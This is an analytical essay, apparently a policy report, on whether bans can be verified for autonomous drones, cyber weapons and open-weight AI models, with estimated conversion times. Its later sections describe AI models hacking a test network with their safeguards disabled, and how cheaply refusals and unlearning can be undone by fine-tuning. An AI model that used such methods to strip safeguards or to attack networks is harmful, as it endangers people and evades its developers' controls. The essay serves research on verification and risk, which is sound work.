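Gubrud and Altmann's case for verifying a ban on development relies partly on trials being too big to hide. The test near Bakhmut needed only ten small aircraft and a stretch of front where drones already flew every day. Researchers with good access did not report it. CSIS studied Ukrainian drones in 2024 and concluded that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield".

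Gubrud and Altmann never expected trials to reveal every weapon. For autonomous weapons aimed at people and at lesser military targets, they would rely on a mixture of inspections, records of human control and investigations of suspicious attacks. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they expect national intelligence to reveal prohibited activity big enough to be a significant strategic threat, which ten quadcopters that killed two soldiers were not.

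A small trial can now precede a large deployment, whereas in 2013 it was reasonable to assume that a powerful weapon would need a programme of matching size. If 50,000 drones already carry a suitable computer, a team can test new software on ten of them and copy it to the rest. The factories, pilots and deliveries would already exist for a lawful weapon.

Much of the testing does not need aircraft. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence keeps a large collection of labelled battlefield footage and lets approved companies train their models on parts of it. A separate set of images shows the same kinds of vehicle under camouflage, behind bushes or beneath anti-drone nets, so engineers can measure how often a model makes mistakes. Every lawful flight with a camera can add material to such a collection. Training soldiers also leaves few traces, because operators can learn to use these autonomous functions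 in 30 minutes to a day.

The whole sequence, from searching to impact, still needs to be tested in flight, in bad weather and among decoys. Ten flights are a small sample for a commander deciding whether to trust a weapon near his own troops. Tom's Hardware cites an academic's conclusion that the 2024 test must have shown the military value of keeping humans in control. That is a guess, since nobody has published the results, but an army that wanted a dependable weapon would probably have run more flights than one that only wanted to know whether the weapon could kill.

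The argument still holds up best for swarms, which Ukraine had tried only in small experiments, according to CSIS. Even here, outsiders know about Auterion's trials because Auterion publicised them. According to Bondar and Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), Ukrainian investigators inferred Russia's apparent move to autonomy, which Russia did not announce, from the wreckage of drones already in combat. These included the V2U and a drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

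The argument from visible trials is stronger for new kinds of aircraft and in peacetime, when there is no fighting to conceal a live test against real vehicles.

### Controlling the parts

If trials reveal so little, states might try to keep the computers out of a rival's drones instead. Western governments have in effect tried this with Russia through sanctions. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of electronic components from captured and crashed Russian weapons, with more than 5,350 entries by January 2026. Among the drone components, Bondar counted 705 that could support AI on board, including 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors.

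American companies made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total. These shares are based on where the manufacturer has its headquarters, not on who sold the part to Russia. Bondar identifies China as the main route by which restricted chips still reach Russia.

The count measures potential and is weak evidence of how many Russian drones use AI. It includes every processor that could in theory run an AI program, even slowly, and sensors such as accelerometers and gyroscopes, which steady a drone in ordinary piloted flight. Bondar herself cautions that the parts do not prove autonomy.

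Still, the figures give little hope that trade controls could verify abstention. Most of these parts are commercial electronics with many civilian uses, and the Molniya's designers relied on them partly because they are difficult to restrict. China also banned sales of key drone components to Ukraine, which still built about 2 million drones in 2024.

Controls could focus on the most capable modules, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer for running AI onboard. Investigators have found it in a V2U and in a Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone. But the same module is also in the Vector, an unarmed German reconnaissance drone with more than 500 systems in Ukraine. Controls on parts may delay a conversion or make it more expensive, particularly for aircraft that have no computer yet, but they come too late for a fleet that already has one.

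### Civilian drones

Civilian drones vary as much as military ones. A simple hobby drone with an analogue camera has no computer that could run a recognition model. DJI's Mavic, which Ukrainian soldiers call the "iPhone of drones", stabilises itself and automates some of its flight. But Ukrainian developers have no direct say in how DJI develops it, so they do most of their own work on first-person-view (FPV) drones.

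Some civilian aircraft are much closer to autonomy than a basic armed FPV drone. The American company Skydio began in 2014 with software that followed athletes. Its X10D, designed mainly for commercial customers and public safety, has six navigation cameras, recognises people and vehicles, and can fly without satellite navigation at heights of up to 300 metres. Skydio has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, mainly for reconnaissance. The X10D has no weapon and no program that would connect recognition to an attack.

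Civilian software can also move into weapons. ZALA Aero, a Russian manufacturer, sells an onboard system called IRRA that scans for fires and for faults in energy infrastructure. An operator of its Lancet attack drone described an aid named "Ira" that guides the drone in its final approach. Bondar infers from the similar names that both use the same underlying software, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

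An inspector learns more by asking whether a drone has a suitable computer and who can change its software than by asking whether it is military or civilian.

### Estimated conversion times

Neither CSIS nor Janes gives a measured conversion time, so the following figures are estimates. They are based mainly on the several weeks to a month that CSIS reports for fitting ZIR's kit. They also draw on how quickly Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones by sound, can learn to recognize a new type of weapon. Its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then retrains the model and updates the stations remotely. Retraining a visual model may take longer.

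Conversion time starts with the first step an agreement forbids, so the table gives one estimate for an agreement that forbids only installation and a longer one for an agreement that also forbids development.

| Class of drone | What is missing | With finished software | If engineers must still develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed, with recognition on board | Attack without confirmation | Minutes to a day per aircraft | Days to several weeks |
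| Armed, with a computer for lock-on | Recognition and target selection | Minutes to a day per aircraft | Several weeks to six months |
| Armed, without a suitable computer | A computer, sometimes a camera, and all the software | Two weeks to two months for the first of a model | Two to nine months |
| Civilian, with a suitable computer | A weapon and a targeting program | Days to several weeks | One to six months |
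| Civilian, without a suitable computer | A weapon, a computer and all the software | Two weeks to three months for the first of a model | Three to twelve months |

Loading the software onto a whole fleet would still be quick. If it took ten minutes per drone, 200 technicians working eight hours a day could update 50,000 Shrikes in a little over five days. For armies that have to add computers, the time would depend on how fast they could buy and install them.

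The estimates in the last column are the least certain, because they depend on what counts as usable. Kokhanovskyy described drones that would kill everything in an area, so their software would need to make few distinctions between targets. A weapon that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians could take years to develop, and no source shows that anyone has built one. A government willing to break its promise may also accept the cruder weapon, so outsiders should plan for the shorter times.

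Cheap computers may be too slow to recognize targets, in which case many lock-on drones would need new hardware. Locked software could also delay conversion. Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard programs so that an enemy cannot copy them from a captured drone. An army that buys a drone with locked software may need the manufacturer's help or a replacement computer to convert it. There would be no such delay if the manufacturer were taking part in the violation.

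## Cyber tools: when defence and attack use the same software

A drone needs at least a different program before it can choose its own targets, but a cyber tool may need no new code to switch from defence to attack. A consultant might break into a client's network on Friday, with the client's written permission, and on Saturday run the same program against a company that never agreed to it. If an agreement forbids attacks, the consultant can go from complying to violating it by entering a new address. A ban on owning attack tools would already have put the consultant in breach on Friday, along with every bank that tests its own defences.

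### Steps that testers and attackers share

Someone who breaks into a network, with or without permission, usually learns what technology the organisation uses, looks for a flaw, gets in, and moves from machine to machine towards something valuable. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes a permitted break-in of this kind in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*. Its red team, staff who play the part of attackers, knew nothing beforehand about the organisation's technology and started with public information. CISA listed the team's actions using MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue in which analysts record the techniques of real intruders, so a reader could not tell from the list alone that the team had permission.

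Searching for flaws reveals even less about intentions. A researcher who finds a hole in a popular program can report it to the maker or keep it for an attack, and can put off the choice for years. Turning the flaw into an *exploit*, code that uses it to gain access or control, doesn't reveal the researcher's intention either, because defenders also write exploits to show that a flaw is serious. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, studied about 200 exploits in 2017 and found that a typical one took 22 days to develop. Under a treaty that forbade writing exploits for attack, the conversion time would therefore be about three weeks, but outsiders would have no way of knowing when the work had begun.

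The final stage of an attack is easier to distinguish from defensive work. A tester ends by reporting to the system's owner, while an attacker may steal or destroy data. A program built to wreck one particular installation also has little use in defence. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian enrichment centrifuges around 2010, took effect only on equipment set up like the plant's. An inspector who found it before it was used would have had good evidence of its purpose, but only if its makers had first given the inspector access to the computer that held it.

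Reinhold and Reuter (2024) consider established verification measures hard to apply in cyberspace. Inspectors learn little from counting copies of a program, for example, if its owner can make another in a second and store it abroad.

### A model that writes its own tools

Inspectors might still find finished attack tools in storage, but this is less likely now that a general AI model can write the tools it needs during the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the most striking evidence of this on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

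Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated network for testing attacks. It imitates the office systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately included a weak route in its earlier ranges for the models to find, but it didn't include one here. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems. Their only goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems, and AISI gave them no directions for doing so.

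OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), drawing on the institute's technical paper, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

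The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders responding to alarms, so the runs don't show whether the models could have stayed hidden from a security team. AISI also switched off one Windows security feature because it worked badly inside the simulation. A mistake in setting up a router let the models reach internal services without first breaking through the company's outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately.

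A company that wants to know how safe it is should take these conditions seriously. They are less reassuring to someone verifying a state's promise, because a state that controls a model can run it without safeguards and can obtain a foothold in other ways, such as by bribing an employee. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level in several ways, such as by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

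The 15.4 hours include both making and using the tools. Afterwards the owner can delete the tools and keep the model, which can also be used for ordinary work such as writing accounting software. An inspector who arrived the next day would find only what a law-abiding company might also have. Even daily inspections would leave no warning margin, since the attack could be over before the next visit.

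A commercial model that runs on its developer's own servers is a partial exception. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards and offers approved security users a more permissive version, with monitoring. The company decides who may use the model for break-ins, and could later use its records to check what a customer did. If a state runs the model itself, no outside company has such records.

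### How far open-weight models lag behind

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also use it without the developer monitoring them. The latest measurement of how far open models trail closed ones is in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers models up to June 2026. On cyber tasks, the best open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

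AISI measured this in two ways. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. On The Last Ones, an older and weakly defended range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

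The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. The table combines them with results from earlier and later AISI tests.

| Model | Weights | Range | Result |
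|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Closed | The Last Ones, 32 steps | Finished 3 of 10 runs, 22 steps on average |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Open | The Last Ones | 11 steps on average |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Open | The Last Ones | Finished 1 of 10 runs, 17 steps on average |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Closed | Zero Energy, no planted route | Finished 12 of 12 runs |

UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate how many months Kimi K3 trails closed models. But AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, averaged 16 steps on the same range, which would put Kimi K3 about five months behind. The two institutes found a larger gap on a test of exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, where the best closed models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

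If the gap of four to seven months held, an open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. This projection is rough, and AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the large advances closed models have made since April.

Some developers are trying to limit their models' cyber capabilities. ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is close to a promise not to build the capability. Outsiders can check it by testing the published model, but those tests can't show what further training could add.

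### Limiting who may sell the tools

Governments have mostly tried to control the trade in cyber tools instead of their possession. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which more than 40 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its lists in December 2013. The immediate concern was surveillance software that European companies had sold to repressive governments. Reinhold and Reuter count the arrangement among the first approaches to arms control in this field in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* (2024).

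The drafters knew about the overlap with defence, so they controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. They also excluded debuggers and other tools for reverse-engineering software. When the US Department of Commerce proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, security companies and researchers still objected that they might need an export licence to tell a foreign manufacturer about a flaw in its own product. The department withdrew its proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate the controls.

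In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". A researcher no longer needs a licence under this control to send a working exploit to the company that has to fix the flaw. The exemption depends on why someone sends a file and to whom, so an official cannot tell from the file alone whether the export was lawful. The controls also apply only to exports, so a state can develop any tool it likes at home. China, a major cyber power, is not a member.

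In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restricting exports of AI tools that find flaws. The split is similar to Wassenaar's, with a stricter rule for what looks offensive and a looser one for what defenders also need, but a general model could both generate malware and find flaws.

In February 2024 Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, which brings together states, firms and civil society groups to deal with companies that sell hacking tools and services. In April 2025 more than 20 states supported a voluntary code of practice, under which they should use these tools lawfully, supervise their use and regulate the companies that sell them. The code allows police and intelligence services to keep buying the tools. It doesn't provide for inspectors, so outsiders have to rely on what states publish and what journalists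 and researchers find on victims' phones.

### Comparing secret stocks of flaws

Intelligence services keep some software flaws secret so that they can use them, but someone else may find or steal the same flaws. The US National Security Agency lost control of its EternalBlue exploit, and in 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world. A state might be willing to give up a flaw that a rival already knows, but it cannot ask whether the rival knows it without revealing it.

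Reinhold (2024), in *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*, proposes a way to reduce such stocks, along with a classification of cyber weapons and a method for proving that a state was not involved in an attack. He, Reuter and three colleagues worked out the scheme for reducing stocks in detail in *EXTRUST* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Each state describes each of its flaws by the general type of weakness, the affected product and the name of the faulty function in the code. Leaving out free text makes it more likely that two states will describe the same flaw identically.
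2. A program turns each description into a hash.
3. The states jointly work out the largest number of flaws that any of them is submitting. The others add random dummy entries until all the lists are equally long, which hides how many flaws each state has.
4. For every entry, a state supplies two random codes, one to signal a match and the other to signal no match.
5. Their computers compare the lists using *multi-party computation*, a method that calculates a joint result without revealing any party's input to the others.
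6. The calculation returns one of the two codes for each entry. Everyone sees the code, but only the state that supplied it knows which flaw it refers to and what it signals.

A state that learns of a match knows that at least one other participant has the same flaw, though not which one. It can then report the flaw to the manufacturer, but the scheme does not force it to.

The multi-party computation is needed because a hash hides the text behind it only if the text is hard to guess. Reinhold and colleagues first built a simpler prototype in which states put their hashes into a shared record. They found that a state could generate plausible descriptions of flaws, hash them and look for matches in its own copy of the record without anyone noticing. In the final version, states never receive each other's hashes.

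The calculation is slow but practical for a small group. Five states with 500 flaws each would need about 31 minutes, and ten states with 1,000 flaws each would need three and a half hours. These estimates come from a stand-in calculation of the same size on a simulated network. The time grows steeply with the number of states, but the states could hand the work to a few independent servers if they trusted the operators not to collude.

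The scheme misses a match if two analysts classify the same flaw differently. Reinhold and colleagues accept this because false matches would be worse, since a state might give up a valuable flaw that nobody else had. They have not yet tested whether experts working separately would produce matching descriptions. States could also collude to manipulate the results. A state could submit a flaw it only suspects, to find out whether a rival has it, but it would have to guess the description exactly.

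A more basic limit is that the scheme compares only what states choose to submit. A state could submit its least valuable flaws and withhold the best, and no other participant could tell. Even honest states may find few matches. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders publicly disclose only about 6 percent of the flaws in a secret stock within a year. The stocks of two intelligence services with similar targets might overlap more, but nobody outside those services has the data.

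AI could make the scheme more or less effective. If many states use similar models to search the same programs, they will probably find more of the same flaws, so the scheme would produce more matches. But AI could also help states replace surrendered flaws more quickly. In either case, the scheme could reduce the number of flaws held by states that admit to having them, but it couldn't verify a promise to have none.

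### The American and Chinese promise of 2015

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise covered only how they used their cyber tools, so both could keep all of them and continue to spy on each other for national security. They agreed to regular talks between ministers but not to inspections, so evidence of a violation had to come from the victims and the security firms protecting them.

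That evidence came within a month, when CrowdStrike, an American security firm, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its customers, all technology or pharmaceutical companies. It dated the first attempt to the day after the announcement and said it had stopped the attacks. It inferred a commercial motive because such companies hold little that matters to national security.

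Longer-term data were more encouraging. In June 2016 FireEye, another American firm, published *Red Line Drawn*, an analysis of 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed to be based in China. The number of networks these groups had broken into at any one time fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. This was evidence of a change in behaviour, and obtaining it did not require inspecting Chinese computers.

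FireEye's figures were much weaker evidence that the promise had caused the change. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese operations, and pressure from Washington, which had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies after the promise. FireEye could count only the break-ins it discovered, so its figures would also have fallen if the hackers had become more careful.

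American officials later concluded that China was not complying. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the US Department of Justice charged two men with stealing data from companies in at least a dozen countries, partly through the firms that managed their computer systems. It alleged that the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the thefts violated the promise. China denied the accusations.

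The dispute was hard to settle partly because of how the two governments had worded the promise. A company's records can show that someone copied the design of a jet engine, but not whether the thief wanted it for an air force, which the promise allowed, or for a commercial manufacturer, which it forbade. Investigators would have to trace the design to a competitor, which might take years to build anything from it. The words "knowingly support" raised a similar problem when the hackers were contractors who might also have been stealing for themselves.

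### Promises about targets

Verifying a promise to stay out of specific targets doesn't require knowing an intruder's motive. Suppose two states agree not to enter the control systems of each other's power grids for any reason. Grid operators could then treat any intrusion by the other state as a violation, whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare sabotage. The voluntary norms that United Nations experts agreed on in 2015 are narrower. Under them, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, so an intruder who waits inside a power grid for years may not have violated the norms.

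Such a promise can also provide some warning. An intruder usually has to be inside a power grid's network for a while before causing a blackout, so the operator may notice in time. Better monitoring gives the operator more warning, so spending on defence also improves verification. But a missed intrusion looks the same as compliance, and faster attacks leave less time to notice.

The victim also has to work out who the intruder was. Attackers often work through hijacked or rented computers in other countries, so an address in the records may belong to another victim. Reinhold's method for proving non-involvement could help if an accused state kept trustworthy records of the traffic leaving its networks. But its records would cover only the networks it had declared, and an intelligence officer could easily avoid those by renting a server abroad.

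## Open models: what further training can add or restore

Someone who rents a server abroad can also use it to retrain an open-weight model, and the model's developer will probably never find out. A test of the published model doesn't cover such changes. The results UK AISI and CAISI reported for Kimi K3, for example, describe only the original version.

Further training can remove a model's refusals, draw out knowledge the model already has, or teach it something new. These changes differ greatly in cost and in how much a test of the original model reveals about the result.

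### Refusals, hidden knowledge and new skills

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer. Removing the refusals is cheap. *Kimi K2.5*, an online summary of a safety evaluation from April 2026, describes a tester who spent less than $500 on compute and about ten hours of work on an earlier Moonshot model. Its refusal rate on dangerous requests fell from 100 to 5 percent, and it kept its core abilities. The evaluators had found the original about as capable in dual-use fields as the closed models GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*

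*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites a cost of less than $200 to remove the safety training from an open model with 70 billion parameters. It also presents a pilot study in which Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 models. Overall, the models fully refused 57 percent of the requests, but two models without their safety training complied with 89 and 100 percent. Removing refusals can make a model less capable, especially a very large one, and the commentary notes that nobody has publicly established whether the newest large models resist such removal.

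Some developers also try to suppress dangerous knowledge after the initial training, which researchers call *unlearning*. This often only hides the knowledge, but a tester may conclude that it is gone because the model answers badly even when it doesn't refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have consistently undone such safeguards within several hundred training steps or fewer, each a small adjustment of the weights. A test of the original model therefore gives only a lower limit on what it knows.

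Teaching a model something new usually takes more compute, suitable data and people who can judge the results. Testing the original model shows what it can do before that training, but not how much the training could add.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous others could make the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger version to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. For biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

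*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has skilled engineers and a compute budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's most effective training methods. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, another to do well in biology with the help of a web browser and expert data, and a third to solve 264 hacking exercises from competitions.

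Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no harm to the model's general abilities. The biology training also had a large effect on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero on these because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20 percent. Anyone who tested only the released model would have missed this. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created extra training data for that task.

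The hacking version barely improved. Its gains on professional-level exercises were within the margin of error, and it failed on every simulated network unless testers gave it hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

In OpenAI's own tests, the retrained versions beat the company's closed model o3 only once, by one point on a biology test. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either, and the company released it. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests.

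Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's limit. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and did not train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its initial training. They also warn against judging each release only by comparison with existing models, because a series of small advances could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

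The main difficulty for an outsider is that a half-hearted attempt to make a model dangerous can produce the same reassuring result as a thorough one. OpenAI had good reason to be thorough, and its methods were probably better than most attackers'. But it was also deciding whether to release its own product, and it did not publish the retrained models or the details of their training.

### A large gain from the same base model

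OpenAI's result on hacking is already a poor guide to what further training can achieve. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model's download page, both use the same base model, and "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the initial phase. Within a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks that required exploiting software flaws, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. On another exploitation test, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

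Z.ai first offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June, according to Dataconomy, so the two announcements were about two months apart. The training may have begun earlier, and Z.ai has the staff and computers of a full developer. It also improved the model's coding and its ability to work through long tasks, and weakness in general skills like these had held back gpt-oss. The two results are therefore compatible, but a June test that did not find the capability in GLM-5.2 would have been weak evidence of what its base model could do by August.

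On its page, Z.ai calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model by having it practise cyber tasks. Both can be true, since a company may aim for some improvement and get much more. This possibility complicates any promise based on intent, because a developer whose model reached the forbidden level could honestly say that it had not intended that.

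### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A little further training cannot restore knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether leaving dangerous texts out of the initial training would therefore protect for longer than suppressing the knowledge afterwards.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that could have both peaceful and hostile uses. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. A more selective two-stage filter used less than 1 percent of the compute needed for training. They tested the models with fairly harmless exam questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered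 models did much worse on these questions, with no visible loss in other subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology to the filtered models. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, a run that took about 17 hours on two processors. Safeguards added after the initial training had failed more than ten times sooner.

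The difference was even clearer after training on harmless, unrelated text, which quickly restored biology knowledge that the researchers had suppressed in other models but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. An inspector could use the same test to find out whether a developer had removed knowledge or only hidden it.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to this protection. Their models were small and less capable than other open models of the same size. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example from a web search. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The datasets and questions for the biology test and related material had cost more than $200,000.

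Filtering also worked less well for gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model without the reduction. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that removing a whole scientific field gives lasting protection, but that removing a niche topic or examples of bad behaviour, such as toxic language, does not. It is still unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

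*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still says that filtering makes a model more than ten times as resistant to tampering as safeguards added later do. However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. After a preparatory step that took little compute, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one within 293 training steps, answering 69.3 percent of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9 percent for the unfiltered model.

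The retest suggests that the figure of 10,000 steps depends much more on the particular attack than on the model. It does not show that filtering is useless. Rosati and colleagues ran each condition only three times and stopped after far fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues did. On questions that the models had not seen in training, the filtered model still trailed, with 54 percent correct against 60 percent.

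Rosati and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caution. Suppose an inspector measures some property *g* of a released model and uses it to derive *B*(*g*), a guaranteed minimum number of training steps that an attacker needs. The guarantee holds only if the fastest attack on every model with that value of *g* takes at least *B*(*g*) steps. If *g* is the amount of information the model contains about the forbidden subject, two models with the same *g* can need very different numbers of steps to learn the subject, and *B*(*g*) cannot exceed the smaller number. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple model that contains none of the information and learns it in a single step. Even proof that the dangerous texts were absent from the training data would therefore not establish a conversion time.

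### Estimated conversion times

The figures below are estimates for someone who already has the weights, suitable computers and training software.

| Change | Evidence | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | About ten hours of work on Kimi K2.5 | Hours to a few days |
| Reviving suppressed knowledge | Several hundred training steps or fewer | Hours to a few days |
| Teaching facts that filtering removed | Over 17 hours of training in 2025, much less in the 2026 retest | A day with data at hand, otherwise weeks to months |
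| Teaching a complex skill | About two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | One to six months for a team with a developer's resources |

The last two rows are the least certain. Nobody has published a measurement of how long it takes to teach a large, current model a dangerous subject that its developer carefully filtered out of the training data. The time needed to teach a complex skill also depends on how much of that skill the model already has.

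These times apply only to whoever makes the change first. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to a developer's. A professional team can remove the safeguards from a large model and upload the result. An ordinary user's conversion time is then the time it takes to download that model.

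Some conversions are easy to observe, but only after they are complete. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Outsiders can find such models on public websites and test them, which they could never do with an air force's drone software. They cannot find a version that a group keeps private. Removing refusals can take less than a day, which leaves effectively no time for warning.

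### What a developer could promise and show

A developer cannot truthfully promise that nobody will add a dangerous capability to its open model, but it could promise to test the model after deliberate further training and to publish the weights only if the result stayed below an agreed level. Tse and colleagues, who come from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai itself, recommend judging a release by what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model. The developer's promise would be easier to check if it named the score that testers must fail to reach with stated resources, such as a million dollars of compute and a specified set of data. Independent testers could then repeat the attempt with the same budget.

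Developers don't always test the most demanding case. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines described how it had assessed its open-weight Inkling models. It trained variants to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that refusals are not a lasting safeguard for open weights. The experiment is good evidence about what Inkling knew without its refusals, but weaker evidence about what it could learn, because the company does not describe training the variants to become better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI had done.

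A promise to filter the training data concerns the developer's own conduct, so the developer can keep records that prove it kept the promise. An inspector could examine the filter, the list of excluded sources and samples of the remaining text. Published documentation is rarely enough for this, and Casper and colleagues point out that it often omits how much data a developer removed. Publishing the removed documents would be dangerous, because it would give a ready-made collection to anyone who wants to teach a model the subject. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs for that reason, although they released their models. Inspectors might have to read such a collection on the developer's premises.

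Staged release makes a model available to a few people before everyone else. Z.ai said it would give selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and delay releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Outsiders can easily verify a delay, and defenders can use it to repair software. But two weeks is short for repairs on that scale, and too short to repeat a serious worst-case test if the test requires months of training.

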